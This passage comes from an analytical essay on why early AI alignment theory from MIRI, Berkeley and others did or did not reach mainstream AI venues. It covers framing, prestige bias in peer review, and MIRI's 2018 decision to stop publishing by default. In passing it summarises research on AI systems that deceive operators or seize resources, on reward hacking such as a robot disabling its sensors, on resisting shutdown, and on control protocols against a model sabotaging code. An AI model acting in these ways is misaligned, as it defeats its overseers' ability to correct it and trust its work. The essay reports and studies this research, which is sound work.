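MIRI's agenda has no such second selling point. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, start from the claim that humans dominate other species because of their intelligence. They argue that a superintelligent agent would by default have reasons to take resources that people are using and to deceive its operators, and they refer to "smarter-than-human" systems throughout. They also describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to make an oscillator, and it turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. An ordinary paper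 on search algorithms could have opened with this case, but Soares and Fallenstein use it to illustrate, on a small scale, what a superintelligent machine might do.

But MIRI could not simply have borrowed Berkeley's opening, which promised short-term use, because it had chosen its problems by criteria that tend to exclude those with near-term uses. Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems that were "uncrowded", meaning that normal AI research might not solve them. They left out program verification, which they thought crucial, mainly because an active community already studied it. They also wanted tools that would help more with aligned systems in particular than with intelligent systems in general. A topic that helped engineers build better robots in 2014 would usually have failed one of these tests. Berkeley's promise was accurate, since the paper's experiment was about teaching a robot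 by demonstration.

The accepted papers mentioned the long-term concern, though only very briefly in the 2016 paper, and added a nearer-term use. Hadfield-Menell later recalled only one motive as unlikely to get through peer review, and it concerned the limits of people's ability to state their goals, not superintelligence.

### Safety as ordinary engineering

While these papers were being written, other researchers were trying to make the subject respectable. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. More than 70 people had signed it by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The total later passed 8,000.

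The letter never uses the word "superintelligence". Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which few engineers would dispute. The presidents of AAAI and IJCAI signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, along with Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein of MIRI. AAAI's *AI Magazine* printed it that December as Russell, Dietterich and colleagues' *Letter to the Editor* (2015).

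The superintelligence concern went into an accompanying article in the same issue. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) divides its topics into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term half covers topics such as unemployment and who is liable if driverless cars halve road deaths but their manufacturers face 20,000 lawsuits. It also has a section on robust computer science under four headings, each with a plain question or aim.

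- Verification asks whether the engineers built the system right.
- Validity asks whether they built the right system.
- Security is about keeping attackers from manipulating it.
- Control asks whether people can still fix a system that turns out to be wrong.

The long-term half reuses the same four headings. Under validity, for example, Russell and colleagues had already explained that a proof about an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". The agent can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. A badly specified superintelligence is then an extreme case of an error that software engineers often encounter.

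MIRI's topics fit easily into this scheme. Russell and colleagues cite at least five of the six supporting technical reports listed in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), on decision theory, logical uncertainty, self-improving agents, world-models and value learning. They also use MIRI's word "corrigible". They justify the long-term half by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely, and they "vigorously contest" the label "anti-AI". With this framing, MIRI's questions reached the readers of a mainstream AI magazine within a year of the agenda. But they appeared as a list of topics worth studying, which is much easier to publish than a theorem about one of them.

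Soon afterwards, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) went further and argued that the extreme cases were a distraction. It acknowledged that public discussion had centred on superintelligent agents with the wrong objective, citing Bostrom, but argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents" and that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation. It defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from a poorly designed machine learning system, and illustrated five kinds of problem with a robot that cleans an office.

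| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the faster way to clean |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it finds no messes |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone because it can rarely ask whose it is |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from an office on a dangerous factory floor |

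Amodei and colleagues still discuss the long-term concerns, but under new names. They call reward hacking a generalization of "wireheading", an older term for an agent seizing its own reward signal, and MIRI had studied that problem. They also mention that work on assistance games and the shutdown problem might help with side effects.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" added a way to start work. For side effects, it considered penalizing a robot for changing its surroundings, but such a robot would also fight changes made by nature or by other people. It is better to compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can be unsafe, for instance if the robot is carrying a heavy box. Another option was to penalize "empowerment", a measure of how precisely an agent can control its environment. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts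 as only one bit of empowerment, since it is either pressed or not. Anyone with a simulator could test such ideas, and the NeurIPS paper on side effects whose reviewers worried about small grid worlds belongs to this line of work.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) lists MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute under the heading "Futurist Community" in its review of related efforts. It describes MIRI's work as pitched at "a more philosophical level" and not much focused on modern machine learning. Its six authors included all four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors in the 2016 review of MIRI (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano). The people who judged the relevance of MIRI's papers were therefore publicly committed, in the same year, to another way of posing the problem. Their judgement may still have been right, but it was not an independent check on the framing.

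MIRI changed its own presentation that summer. Its 2014 agenda was first titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In the original introduction, preserved in the forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, it "seems clear" that, barring catastrophe, AI will one day match or exceed human general intelligence. The revised version makes this conditional on continued progress. By July 2016 MIRI had dropped "superintelligence" from the title and added "agent foundations". It explained that the new name was meant to distinguish the agenda from a second one. The paper was also due to appear in a book about the technological singularity, so the change was hardly an attempt to appeal to machine learning reviewers.

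MIRI's second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, was framed more like mainstream machine learning. It covers eight research areas, and its guiding question is how to keep "learning systems" aligned with their operators' interests as they become more intelligent and autonomous. MIRI announced that it would spend about half its time on this agenda. Open Philanthropy did not review it in depth because little work on it existed yet. It thought MIRI lacked experience, which a new framing could not supply, and doubted that MIRI had much advantage in a field so close to ordinary machine learning.

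### MIRI's reputation

Separately, Open Philanthropy wrote on its 2016 grant page that MIRI often communicated in "relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". It believed this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, and that others were reluctant to do technical work on AI risk for fear of being associated with MIRI. It also mentioned unprofessional behaviour by staff and saw the potential for more harm of this kind.

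If that is right, framing did damage beyond any single paper, because a reviewer who first met the argument in an off-putting form might have been harder to persuade with a later theorem. But Open Philanthropy gave no examples on the page, and the open letter is some evidence against the claim, because the heads of the two main AI associations signed it alongside Yudkowsky. They may have signed only because the letter was so mild.

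MIRI's staff read the page before it went online. Soares's reply to Lewis that autumn comes closest to addressing communication. He said that MIRI deliberately chose topics it did not expect academia and industry to receive well, often because they look intractable or unimportant from the conventional perspective. In the same discussion, an academic from outside AI and decision theory reported that respect for MIRI's work was steadily rising in universities. Neither addressed the charge that MIRI had put other researchers off.

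### Krueger's case for legible work

David Krueger, a machine learning and AI safety academic, later made a broader complaint about safety researchers outside universities and the big laboratories. They told him that they had no need to publish because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Krueger answered that they were ignoring people they did not know, some with valuable expertise, at a time when machine learning researchers were becoming interested in alignment. When they replied that nobody had the time or motivation to learn to write papers for publication, he concluded that the problem was incentives and that funders should require legible results. He also suggested, cynically by his own account, that not publishing protects a researcher's territory, because newcomers have to come and ask and nobody more skilled turns up to show that the work is wrong.

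His argument is more about form than subject. A researcher can follow his advice and still write about superintelligence, as long as an outside reader can find the claim, check it and see how it relates to earlier work.

The main objection in the comments was that publishing takes time away from research. A researcher who had worked on alignment full-time for two years thought that, for some people, getting results into a machine learning conference could cut research time by half or more and might change what they chose to study. The researcher also thought that a blog post without jargon takes far less time and has a similar chance of being read. Other commenters replied that the author does the work of publishing but most of the benefit goes to other people, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little. One added that researchers can easily mistake their work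 for progress when a referee would quickly see that it repeats something already known.

Several commenters thought a preprint would be enough, because it can be cited and avoids the wait for reviewers. They disagreed about how much work a preprint takes. One said a forum post that already looks like a paper may need little more than conversion to a PDF. Another, who had helped turn two sets of forum ideas into preprints, said both needed substantial rewriting and were worth the effort.

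A third worry was that academic publishing rewards the wrong problems. Commenters complained about pressure to follow fashions, split results into many papers and choose small, clearly solvable questions over large ones. MIRI's theorists had reason to fear this, since they had set out to work on questions that normal research would neglect. Yet one of the harshest critics of journals advised people to publish. This commenter had shown forum articles to machine learning researchers, who said they had never heard of the author, or could not tell what the text meant and so could not even call it wrong. The IJCAI reviewers reacted similarly, though more politely, to *Inductive Coherence*. MIRI's papers were formal enough, but readers had to know the forum discussions to see why the results mattered.

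### Papers that say "existential risk"

A clean test of framing would be to submit the same result twice, once with the risk in the title and once without. Nobody has done that for these theories. In *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare* (2025), the economist Jakub Growiec describes what looks like half of that test, the submission with the risk in the title. He and Klaus Prettner wrote *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper on growth and existential risk. Audiences at conferences and seminars liked it, but seven journals then rejected it without sending it to referees. *Futures*, a journal about anticipating the future, replied that the topic was outside its scope.

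When a journal finally sent the paper out for review, the referees said its probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support. One found the definitions of alignment and corrigibility "overly abstract" and wanted practical ways to implement them. The referees also objected that the paper treated an AI takeover as irreversible. Growiec answered that no data on human extinction can exist, and that the main argument did not depend on particular probabilities, because in most circumstances even a very small chance of extinction justifies spending more on reducing it.

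Growiec blames a preference for empirical work and a fear of the subject itself. In a separate comment, he adds that reviewers "hate unfamiliar setups" and that modest changes to established models are much easier to publish. His experience cannot show how much each of these mattered, because his paper was theoretical, unusual and about extinction. Another researcher replied that about ten papers on transformative AI had passed peer review after many rejections, and that work on surviving a nuclear winter was even harder to publish. Economics journals also have a different audience from machine learning conferences.

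The subject no longer keeps papers out of those conferences. In 2024, ICLR accepted *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, in which Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann argue that artificial general intelligence could learn goals that conflict with human interests. The same year, ICML accepted *AI Control* by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, who tested ways of getting useful code from a model that might be deliberately sabotaging it. In 2025, ICML accepted *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, which Krueger co-wrote, in its track for position papers, where authors argue for a view.

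These papers are later than MIRI's, but they also connect the danger to things their reviewers already know how to judge. Ngo and colleagues explain the danger through the training methods that ICLR's reviewers use themselves, and Greenblatt and colleagues ran experiments on existing language models. A reviewer who doubted the long-term argument could still check whether the explanation based on training was plausible or the safeguards worked. *The Off-Switch Game* gave its reviewers a similar way to judge it in 2017, while *Inductive Coherence* did not. Framing still matters because authors have to make this connection, but they no longer need to play down the danger, and the Berkeley researchers hardly did so even in 2017.

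## Whether institutions and sponsors explain acceptance

The Berkeley researchers could write about humanity losing control of its machines and still get into IJCAI, but they worked at a university where Stuart Russell and Pieter Abbeel were already prominent in AI. Such a university can help a paper through its name, its training or its pressure to publish. MIRI had little of any of these, so comparing it with Berkeley cannot show which of them mattered. Experiments on peer review have measured how much a famous name helps, and the papers that MIRI's staff wrote with outsiders offer some evidence about training and pressure to publish.

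### Supervisors and sponsors

Hadfield-Menell was a graduate student on a US National Science Foundation fellowship when he wrote the 2016 paper on assistance games with three Berkeley professors, Abbeel, Dragan and Russell. The sponsors they acknowledge include DARPA (the US military's research agency), Berkeley Deep Drive (a university centre for research on automated driving), the Future of Life Institute, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

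The Center for Human-Compatible AI hardly existed yet. Its founding grant from Open Philanthropy, $5,555,550 over five years, was dated 29 August 2016 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). The conference's submission deadline was at the end of May, so the grant came too late to explain how the paper got written.

Open Philanthropy (2016) made the grant in the hope that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. It believed that successful philanthropists had often built new fields by funding academic centres, and it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic as focused on the risks of advanced AI as Russell. His other funding was modest, at about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity.

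Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $500,000 that year, and it later paid for Ryan Carey's doctorate at Oxford. All three bodies of theory had the same sponsor, so its identity cannot explain why they appeared in different venues. The grants differed greatly in size, but the best-known Berkeley paper came out before the large grant.

The causal researchers came from a company and a university. Tom Everitt worked at DeepMind, and Shane Legg, one of its co-founders, co-wrote *Agent Incentives*. Carey was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a doctoral student in statistics. He built his thesis from three papers: an extended version of *Agent Incentives*, the UAI paper on shutdown, and one on when an observation is worth having. According to FHI, members of their working group had two papers at AAAI, one at AAMAS (a conference on multi-agent systems) and one in *Synthese*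 within about a year of founding it. Everitt was an author of all four, and the AAMAS paper also described software for working with the diagrams. That was a lot of formal publication for a new research programme, and MIRI had no comparable record.

### What a famous name is worth

The most direct evidence on prestige in computer science comes from WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly split its reviewers into two halves, one that could see authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review) and one that could not (double-blind review). Each of 500 papers was assigned to two reviewers from each half, although some reviews never arrived.

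Tomkins and colleagues used the scores from reviewers who saw no names as a measure of each paper's quality, then examined whether seeing the names changed other reviewers' judgments of papers of similar quality.

| Paper has an author who is | Odds of a favourable score multiplied by | A 25% chance becomes about |
|---|---|---|
| Famous (at least 3 earlier WSDM papers and 100 papers in all) | 1.63 | 35% |
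| At one of the top 50 universities for computer science | 1.58 | 34% |
| At Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 2.10 | 41% |

These effects are large, and Berkeley and DeepMind, which Google owns, would have benefited from them. But WSDM reviewers request the papers they want to review, and those who saw names requested fewer papers and preferred ones from top universities and companies, so some may have favored those papers before reading them. The experiment also ended before reviewers discussed the papers, so it measured scores, not acceptances.

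A finance experiment found a stronger effect. The Nobel-winning economist Vernon Smith wrote a paper with Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher with 42 citations. They and four colleagues worked with a journal to invite 3,300 researchers to review it. Each invitation named only Smith, only Inoua or neither. According to *Pandora's Box*, a short account of the experiment, 38.5% of those who saw Smith's name agreed to review, against 28.5% of those who saw Inoua's. People who agree because of a name may also be kinder to the paper, so the researchers randomly gave the reviewers who had agreed without seeing a name a version that named Smith, Inoua or neither.

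*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports that 23% of reviewers recommended rejecting the same paper when it carried the name of Smith, a Nobel laureate, 48% when it carried no name, and 65% when it carried the name of Inoua, who was little known. Anonymity helped Inoua, whose position was closer to that of MIRI's staff.

Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), however, found only weak evidence that an author's country or university affects how scientists rate abstracts. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, they asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts and varied these two details. None of the disciplines was computer science, and a university's name is a weaker signal of status than a Nobel prize.

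### Anonymous review and public preprints

NeurIPS hid authors' names from reviewers in 2016, which should have removed most of the advantage Tomkins and colleagues measured. The machine learning conference ICLR switched to double-blind review in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examined 5,027 submissions from before and after the switch and found that the scores of the most prestigious authors fell significantly. Other changes at the fast-growing conference could have contributed to the drop, but the result agrees with the randomized experiments.

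Preprints weaken this protection, since a reviewer can look up the title. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) anonymously surveyed reviewers at ICML 2021 and at EC, a conference on economics and computation. More than a third admitted to searching online for a paper they were reviewing. At ICML, reviewers had also come across about 11% of preprints from the ten top-ranked institutions without searching for them, compared with 7% of preprints from other institutions.

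However, knowing who the authors are does not seem to change many decisions. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 1,486 ICLR submissions that had been posted early as preprints with similar submissions that had not. Authors may post their best work early, so they used later citations to correct for differences in quality. Early posting raised the chance of acceptance by less than 4 percentage points in seven of their nine analyses, and the effect was not statistically significant in four of the nine. Famous authors and top institutions gained no more than anyone else. They should have gained more if reviewers were using preprints to favour famous names, although small differences between groups are hard to detect.

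The 2016 review process at NeurIPS, then called NIPS, also left room for authors' reputations to influence acceptance. Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017) explain in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* that the 100 area chairs, who supervised the reviewers, could see the authors' names. Each was responsible for 20 to 30 papers, and they made the decisions in pairs. An area chair choosing between two borderline papers would have known if one came from Russell and Abbeel.

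### Four lukewarm reviews

The assistance game paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues may well have been a borderline one. The conference has published four reviews of it, and none is enthusiastic. One reviewer wanted an experiment with real data. Another had a "quite mixed" opinion, calling the proofs hand-wavy and the theoretical results straightforward. A third found the theory not particularly deep and thought the paper's value depended on how realistic the model was. The harshest doubted the paper's technical quality and novelty, and thought the proof of Theorem 1 was either wrong or unclear.

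That last complaint was about the step in which the robot simulates the coordinator. Hadfield-Menell's thesis answers it, but a reader in 2016 could not easily have seen how.

These comments resemble Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI's papers in the same year, so mathematical depth does not separate the two groups very well. However, the Berkeley reviewers praised connections to existing work, and MIRI's papers on logical uncertainty seldom got such praise. One reviewer liked that the new framework covered inverse reinforcement learning and optimal teaching, which the field already knew. Another called the discussion of earlier work very comprehensive. Even the harshest reviewer acknowledged that the paper showed how its approach related to the state of the art.

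Graduate students learn to connect a paper to its readers' existing concepts and assumptions from supervisors who have published at the same conference for years. The assistance game paper did this by testing its readers' assumption that demonstrators are experts. MIRI's researchers could have learned to do the same, and the grain of truth paper, which includes a dictionary of terms, suggests that they knew how. But nobody at MIRI had to check for this before approving a draft.

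### Luck and persistence

Chance plays a large part in whether a paper with lukewarm reviews is accepted. In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs had two independent committees review the same 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that one committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both. They estimate that about half the variation in scores, after adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

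A larger experiment in 2021 had much the same result. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compared two committees' decisions on 882 papers and found that they disagreed on 23%. Committees accepting papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%. Either committee would have rejected half of the papers that the other accepted, and accepted 14.9% of those that the other rejected. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates similar levels of disagreement at ICLR from 2017 to 2025, with no clear trend.

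One acceptance or rejection is weak evidence about a paper, and resubmitting is worthwhile. If every new committee behaved like those of 2021, a rejected paper would have at most a 38% chance of being accepted within three more attempts. The true figure is lower because papers that keep failing are weaker on average, though authors can also improve a paper between attempts. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 to later outlets, including 72 to AAAI, 14 to IJCAI and 11 to UAI.

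Doctoral students have a strong reason to risk rejection. The causal researchers took their ideas from a preprint to a workshop to AAAI in about two years, and a longer version was under review at a journal when Carey submitted his thesis in 2024. MIRI's theorists produced about ten papers on their research agendas between January 2015 and March 2016, so they had enough to submit. After IJCAI's reviewers did not see the point of *Inductive Coherence*, the paper stayed a preprint and its lead author went on to logical induction. This was a sensible use of time for someone who wanted to solve the problem, but a student who needed the publication would probably have rewritten the introduction and tried AAAI.

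### Papers MIRI wrote with outsiders

In 2015 and 2016, several MIRI researchers wrote papers with people from universities and laboratories, and these can be compared with papers written only by MIRI researchers.

| Paper | Where the authors worked | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| *Corrigibility* | MIRI, Oxford | AAAI workshop, 2015 |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | MIRI, Cambridge | Interactive Theorem Proving, 2015 |
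| *Reflective Oracles* | MIRI, Berkeley | Smaller logic conference, 2015 |
| *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* | Australian National University, MIRI | UAI, 2016 |
| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | DeepMind, Oxford and MIRI | UAI, 2016 |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares on agents that seek resources | MIRI | AAAI workshop, 2016 |
| *Inductive Coherence* | MIRI | Preprint, 2016 |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | MIRI | Preprint, 2016 |
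| *Logical Induction* | MIRI | Preprint, 2016; short version in proceedings, 2017 |

The papers that reached UAI and the main theorem-proving conference all had an outside co-author. Papers written by MIRI staff alone appeared at smaller conferences and workshops or remained preprints. This fits the institutional explanation, but the sample is tiny, and outsiders presumably joined projects that already interested their fields.

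Prestige explains the pattern poorly. *Corrigibility* had an Oxford affiliation but appeared only at a workshop, and *Reflective Oracles* did not reach a leading AI conference despite its Berkeley affiliation. Jan Leike, first author of the grain of truth paper, was a doctoral student in Australia and not yet famous. Alexander Turner was a doctoral student at Oregon State University, well outside the usual list of elite AI departments, when NeurIPS accepted his work on power-seeking. DeepMind researchers released *AI Safety Gridworlds* only as a preprint.

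The successful co-authors did bring ties to research communities that had their own questions. Leike's supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had listed the grain of truth problem as open seven years before it was solved. Ramana Kumar, the Cambridge co-author of the theorem-proving paper, worked on the kind of proof systems that paper's conference was about. Both co-authors were also at institutions where publishing was a normal part of the job.

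Stuart Armstrong's papers are the most direct evidence on sponsorship, because he had ties to both Oxford's institute and MIRI. He wrote *Corrigibility* with MIRI's staff and *Safely Interruptible Agents* with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, a year apart and on nearly the same subject. UAI accepted the second paper despite his connection to MIRI. Unlike the first, it had a positive result, about algorithms that reinforcement learning researchers already used. Orseau may have contributed the focus on those algorithms, or the two may simply have found a better result.

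### The groups since 2024

Being part of Oxford University did not keep the Future of Humanity Institute open. The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024, two months before Carey submitted his thesis. MIRI also ended its agent foundations work in 2024. The causal research continued at DeepMind, where Everitt co-wrote the 2025 ICML paper on world models.

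Berkeley's centre has had the steadiest support. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a second grant of $11,955,246, more than twice the first. Good Ventures funds most of the grants recommended by Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). The grant was to expand the centre's research and student training over five years from January 2021, so it was due to end around the start of 2026. Russell and his students and colleagues were still publishing theorems about assistance games at ICML that summer.

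## MIRI's decision to stop publishing by default

MIRI's researchers chose which papers to submit, so a paper's absence from a conference does not mean that reviewers rejected it. MIRI's theory had been largely missing from the main conferences for years before MIRI adopted its nondisclosure policy in November 2018, so its earlier attitude to publishing matters at least as much as the policy.

### From outreach to papers

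For much of its history, MIRI wrote little that a conference could have accepted. It took up the alignment problem around 2003, when Yudkowsky stopped believing that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. MIRI says that from about 2006 to 2012 it mainly tried to build communities interested in existential risk and better reasoning. After three months of planning, with advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI (2013) decided to cut back public outreach and concentrate on "Friendly AI math research", its name at the time for the mathematics of alignment.

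In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Luke Muehlhauser was delighted that mathematics had attracted academics much faster than philosophy or forecasting had. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft of MIRI's first mathematical result within hours of its publication. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute produced about as much public research on Friendly AI that year as in all earlier years combined.

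MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) then left most outreach to others, including the Future of Humanity Institute and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Two years later, Russell's group had a paper at NeurIPS. Because MIRI was in effect relying on others to win over mainstream AI researchers, it had less reason to care whether its own papers reached them.

Soares partly reversed this when he became executive director in 2015. He expected the biggest change to be more engagement with mainstream academia. MIRI doubled its core research team that year and built closer ties with academics and industry. It wanted to appear at top venues such as UAI without imposing a publish-or-perish regime on its staff.

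The roughly ten agenda papers of 2015 and early 2016 reflect both wishes. UAI accepted the grain of truth paper, but MIRI sent most of the others it submitted to places with lighter review. A workshop at AAAI 2016 accepted two, one of them on "quantilizers", agents that pick at random from their better options instead of always taking the best. An AAAI symposium accepted *The Value Learning Problem*, but MIRI chose to present it at an IJCAI workshop instead (MIRI 2016). MIRI did submit papers before 2018, but seldom to a main track. Apart from the IJCAI reviews of *Inductive Coherence*, there is little evidence of main-track rejections.

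In December 2017, MIRI (2017) announced new research directions and said it wanted to hire about ten people over two years, mostly software engineers. It planned to share new insights with leading or up-and-coming AI developers, with whom it was generally on good terms. It also thought that a project able to build advanced AI safely would need "research closure", meaning the project would keep its research private. Neither sharing insights with developers nor keeping research private depended on conference reviewers.

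### The case for keeping results internal

MIRI's new research directions involved building software. It was looking for an optimization method that people could understand better than gradient descent, which is used to train neural networks. Nate Soares announced the policy in 2018 without giving technical details of this work. From then on, MIRI would release a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

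MIRI stopped publishing by default partly to work faster. It thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was likely to cause an existential catastrophe, and the speed of machine learning progress alarmed many of its staff. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes time that researchers could spend on the next idea. Soares compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded what he knew about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later reduced them to three lines of equations, and most scientists lost nothing by waiting for those. But Maxwell worked from Faraday's notes, so the comparison also supports publishing such notes.

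Soares also worried that alignment research might help people build more capable AI. He thought publishing a safety idea like interval arithmetic would be harmless. Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper bound for every number to show how large rounding errors could be, and it makes no calculation faster. But an idea like probability theory could help people build more capable AI, because probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning even though it cannot itself recognize a picture of a cat. Soares could not tell which of the two MIRI's ideas would resemble, and finding out might take years, so he favoured long delays before release.

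MIRI had taken such precautions before. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, wrote that it had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, although the result involved no practical engineering. Soares conceded that the worry matters less if deep learning is already close to AGI, because MIRI's ideas would then have no time to influence AI capabilities. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. Deep learning has advanced so quickly since 2018 that this part of his argument looks much weaker.

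According to Soares, the worry also made many MIRI researchers flinch away from new ideas before they had worked out whether the ideas might be dangerous. MIRI tried closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room without a long process, and researchers reported thinking more freely there. Soares believed that working in public had kept researchers from considering a wide range of ideas, perhaps including most of the deep ones. His evidence was what researchers, himself included, said about themselves, and he did not compare what they produced in closed and open settings.

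Finally, Soares thought that outsiders would lose little. Machine learning researchers were not using logical induction or functional decision theory, and MIRI had never meant them to. He often met people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood why it had written them. He would have considered secrecy more harmful if the rest of the field had shared MIRI's confusions.

### The missing venue

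In a footnote, Soares gave another reason for his discomfort with academic papers. He knew of no venue in AI where a researcher could report that "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y". Y usually sounds obvious once someone has stated it, so it is hard to present as an impressive result. He admitted that every paper he had written for academic publication did a poor job of explaining what he had been confused about.

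This may be why the IJCAI reviewers did not quite see the point of *Inductive Coherence*. But Soares's claim about venues is too strong, because UAI accepted the grain of truth paper and TARK accepted the short paper on logical induction, both on questions their readers already asked. The field lacked a venue for clearing up confusions that few people outside MIRI had noticed, and a better introduction might have helped more people notice them.

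Soares expected the policy to have serious drawbacks. With less of its work public, MIRI would have fewer chances to try out possible recruits, and donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support. Other safety researchers would learn less from MIRI and give it less feedback, and secrecy would cause social friction and extra administrative work. He hoped to make up some of the loss in recruitment, was not very worried about slowing others down, and expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks in full.

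He wrote that MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because of these costs. By 2018 other groups were doing the outreach and money was less scarce. Before then, MIRI had wanted the recruits, feedback and donations that come with public work. The policy therefore does less to explain why MIRI's early theory was mostly absent from mainstream conferences than why its work after 2018 was.

### After the announcement

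The Axios article *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described the policy as a break with computer science's tradition of openness and called MIRI the first prominent research organization to stop openly publishing all of its findings. AI researchers at the time routinely posted papers online before review. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, thought the step was useful, partly because other researchers could see its consequences. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

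Some of the consequences were visible within months. Early in 2018 Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's agent foundations work, had predicted how much progress MIRI would publish that year in each area. MIRI later printed his predictions beside his ratings of what had come out. On his scale, 1 means limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest.

| Area | Predicted | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
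| World-models for agents that are part of the world | 3 | 1 |
| Trusting a successor or another agent | 2 | 1 |
| Keeping an agent's parts from working against it | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

MIRI had kept more of its work private than Garrabrant expected, and warned readers not to treat the ratings as a measure of its overall progress. It released mostly forum posts. It also produced a few papers, including one that classified the ways a measure stops working once people optimize for it, and presented logical induction at a workshop for economic theorists.

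Soares had meanwhile solved the original version of the tiling problem, which asks how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as well as it does. In the 2018 announcement he said a paper on it would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". He explained that he was not putting much time into writing papers. MIRI's review of the year still listed the paper as forthcoming.

MIRI kept its agent foundations work partly public but made little effort to turn it into conference papers. Garrabrant and his colleague Abram Demski wrote *Embedded Agency*, MIRI's main public statement of its theory in 2018, for anyone to read, and it too appeared on forums. Secrecy therefore cannot be the full explanation, and in this area the habit of writing for a small circle of interested readers probably mattered more than the fear of helping AI developers.

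MIRI later admitted that the new research directions had not succeeded. Because it had kept the technical details private, other researchers had little chance to learn why.

MIRI changed strategy again in 2023. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said in early 2024 that MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Policy and communications would probably take priority over research, and the main goal would be an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

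Readers of the announcement asked why an organization that now had to convince governments still published its views on forums instead of in journals. One person replied that a friendly journalist can get a piece into the media within weeks, while academic publishing takes ten to a hundred times as long. Another pointed out that MIRI had held these views for decades and so had plenty of time to publish in journals. A third commenter feared that MIRI would fail politically and discourage people from doing technical research. The Alignment Research Feed lists a March 2026 MIRI article on how countries could verify an AI agreement, for example by tracking computing power and checking that nobody is doing large training runs.

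### Two authors who gave up

Researchers outside MIRI's staff had their own reasons to avoid peer review. Stuart Armstrong wrote a paper on anthropic decision theory, which concerns how to act when you do not know which of several possible observers you are. He submitted it to seven philosophy journals in turn, including *Mind*, *Synthese* and the *Journal of Philosophy*. All seven rejected it, some at once and others after asking for revisions.

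Some reviewers thought Armstrong's paper unimportant, others were committed to treating the question as one about probabilities, and those who disliked his explanations disagreed about what was wrong with them. Armstrong concluded that the paper fell between specialities. Philosophers who worked on the probabilities saw it as "an interesting irrelevance", because he had answered a different question and called theirs meaningless.

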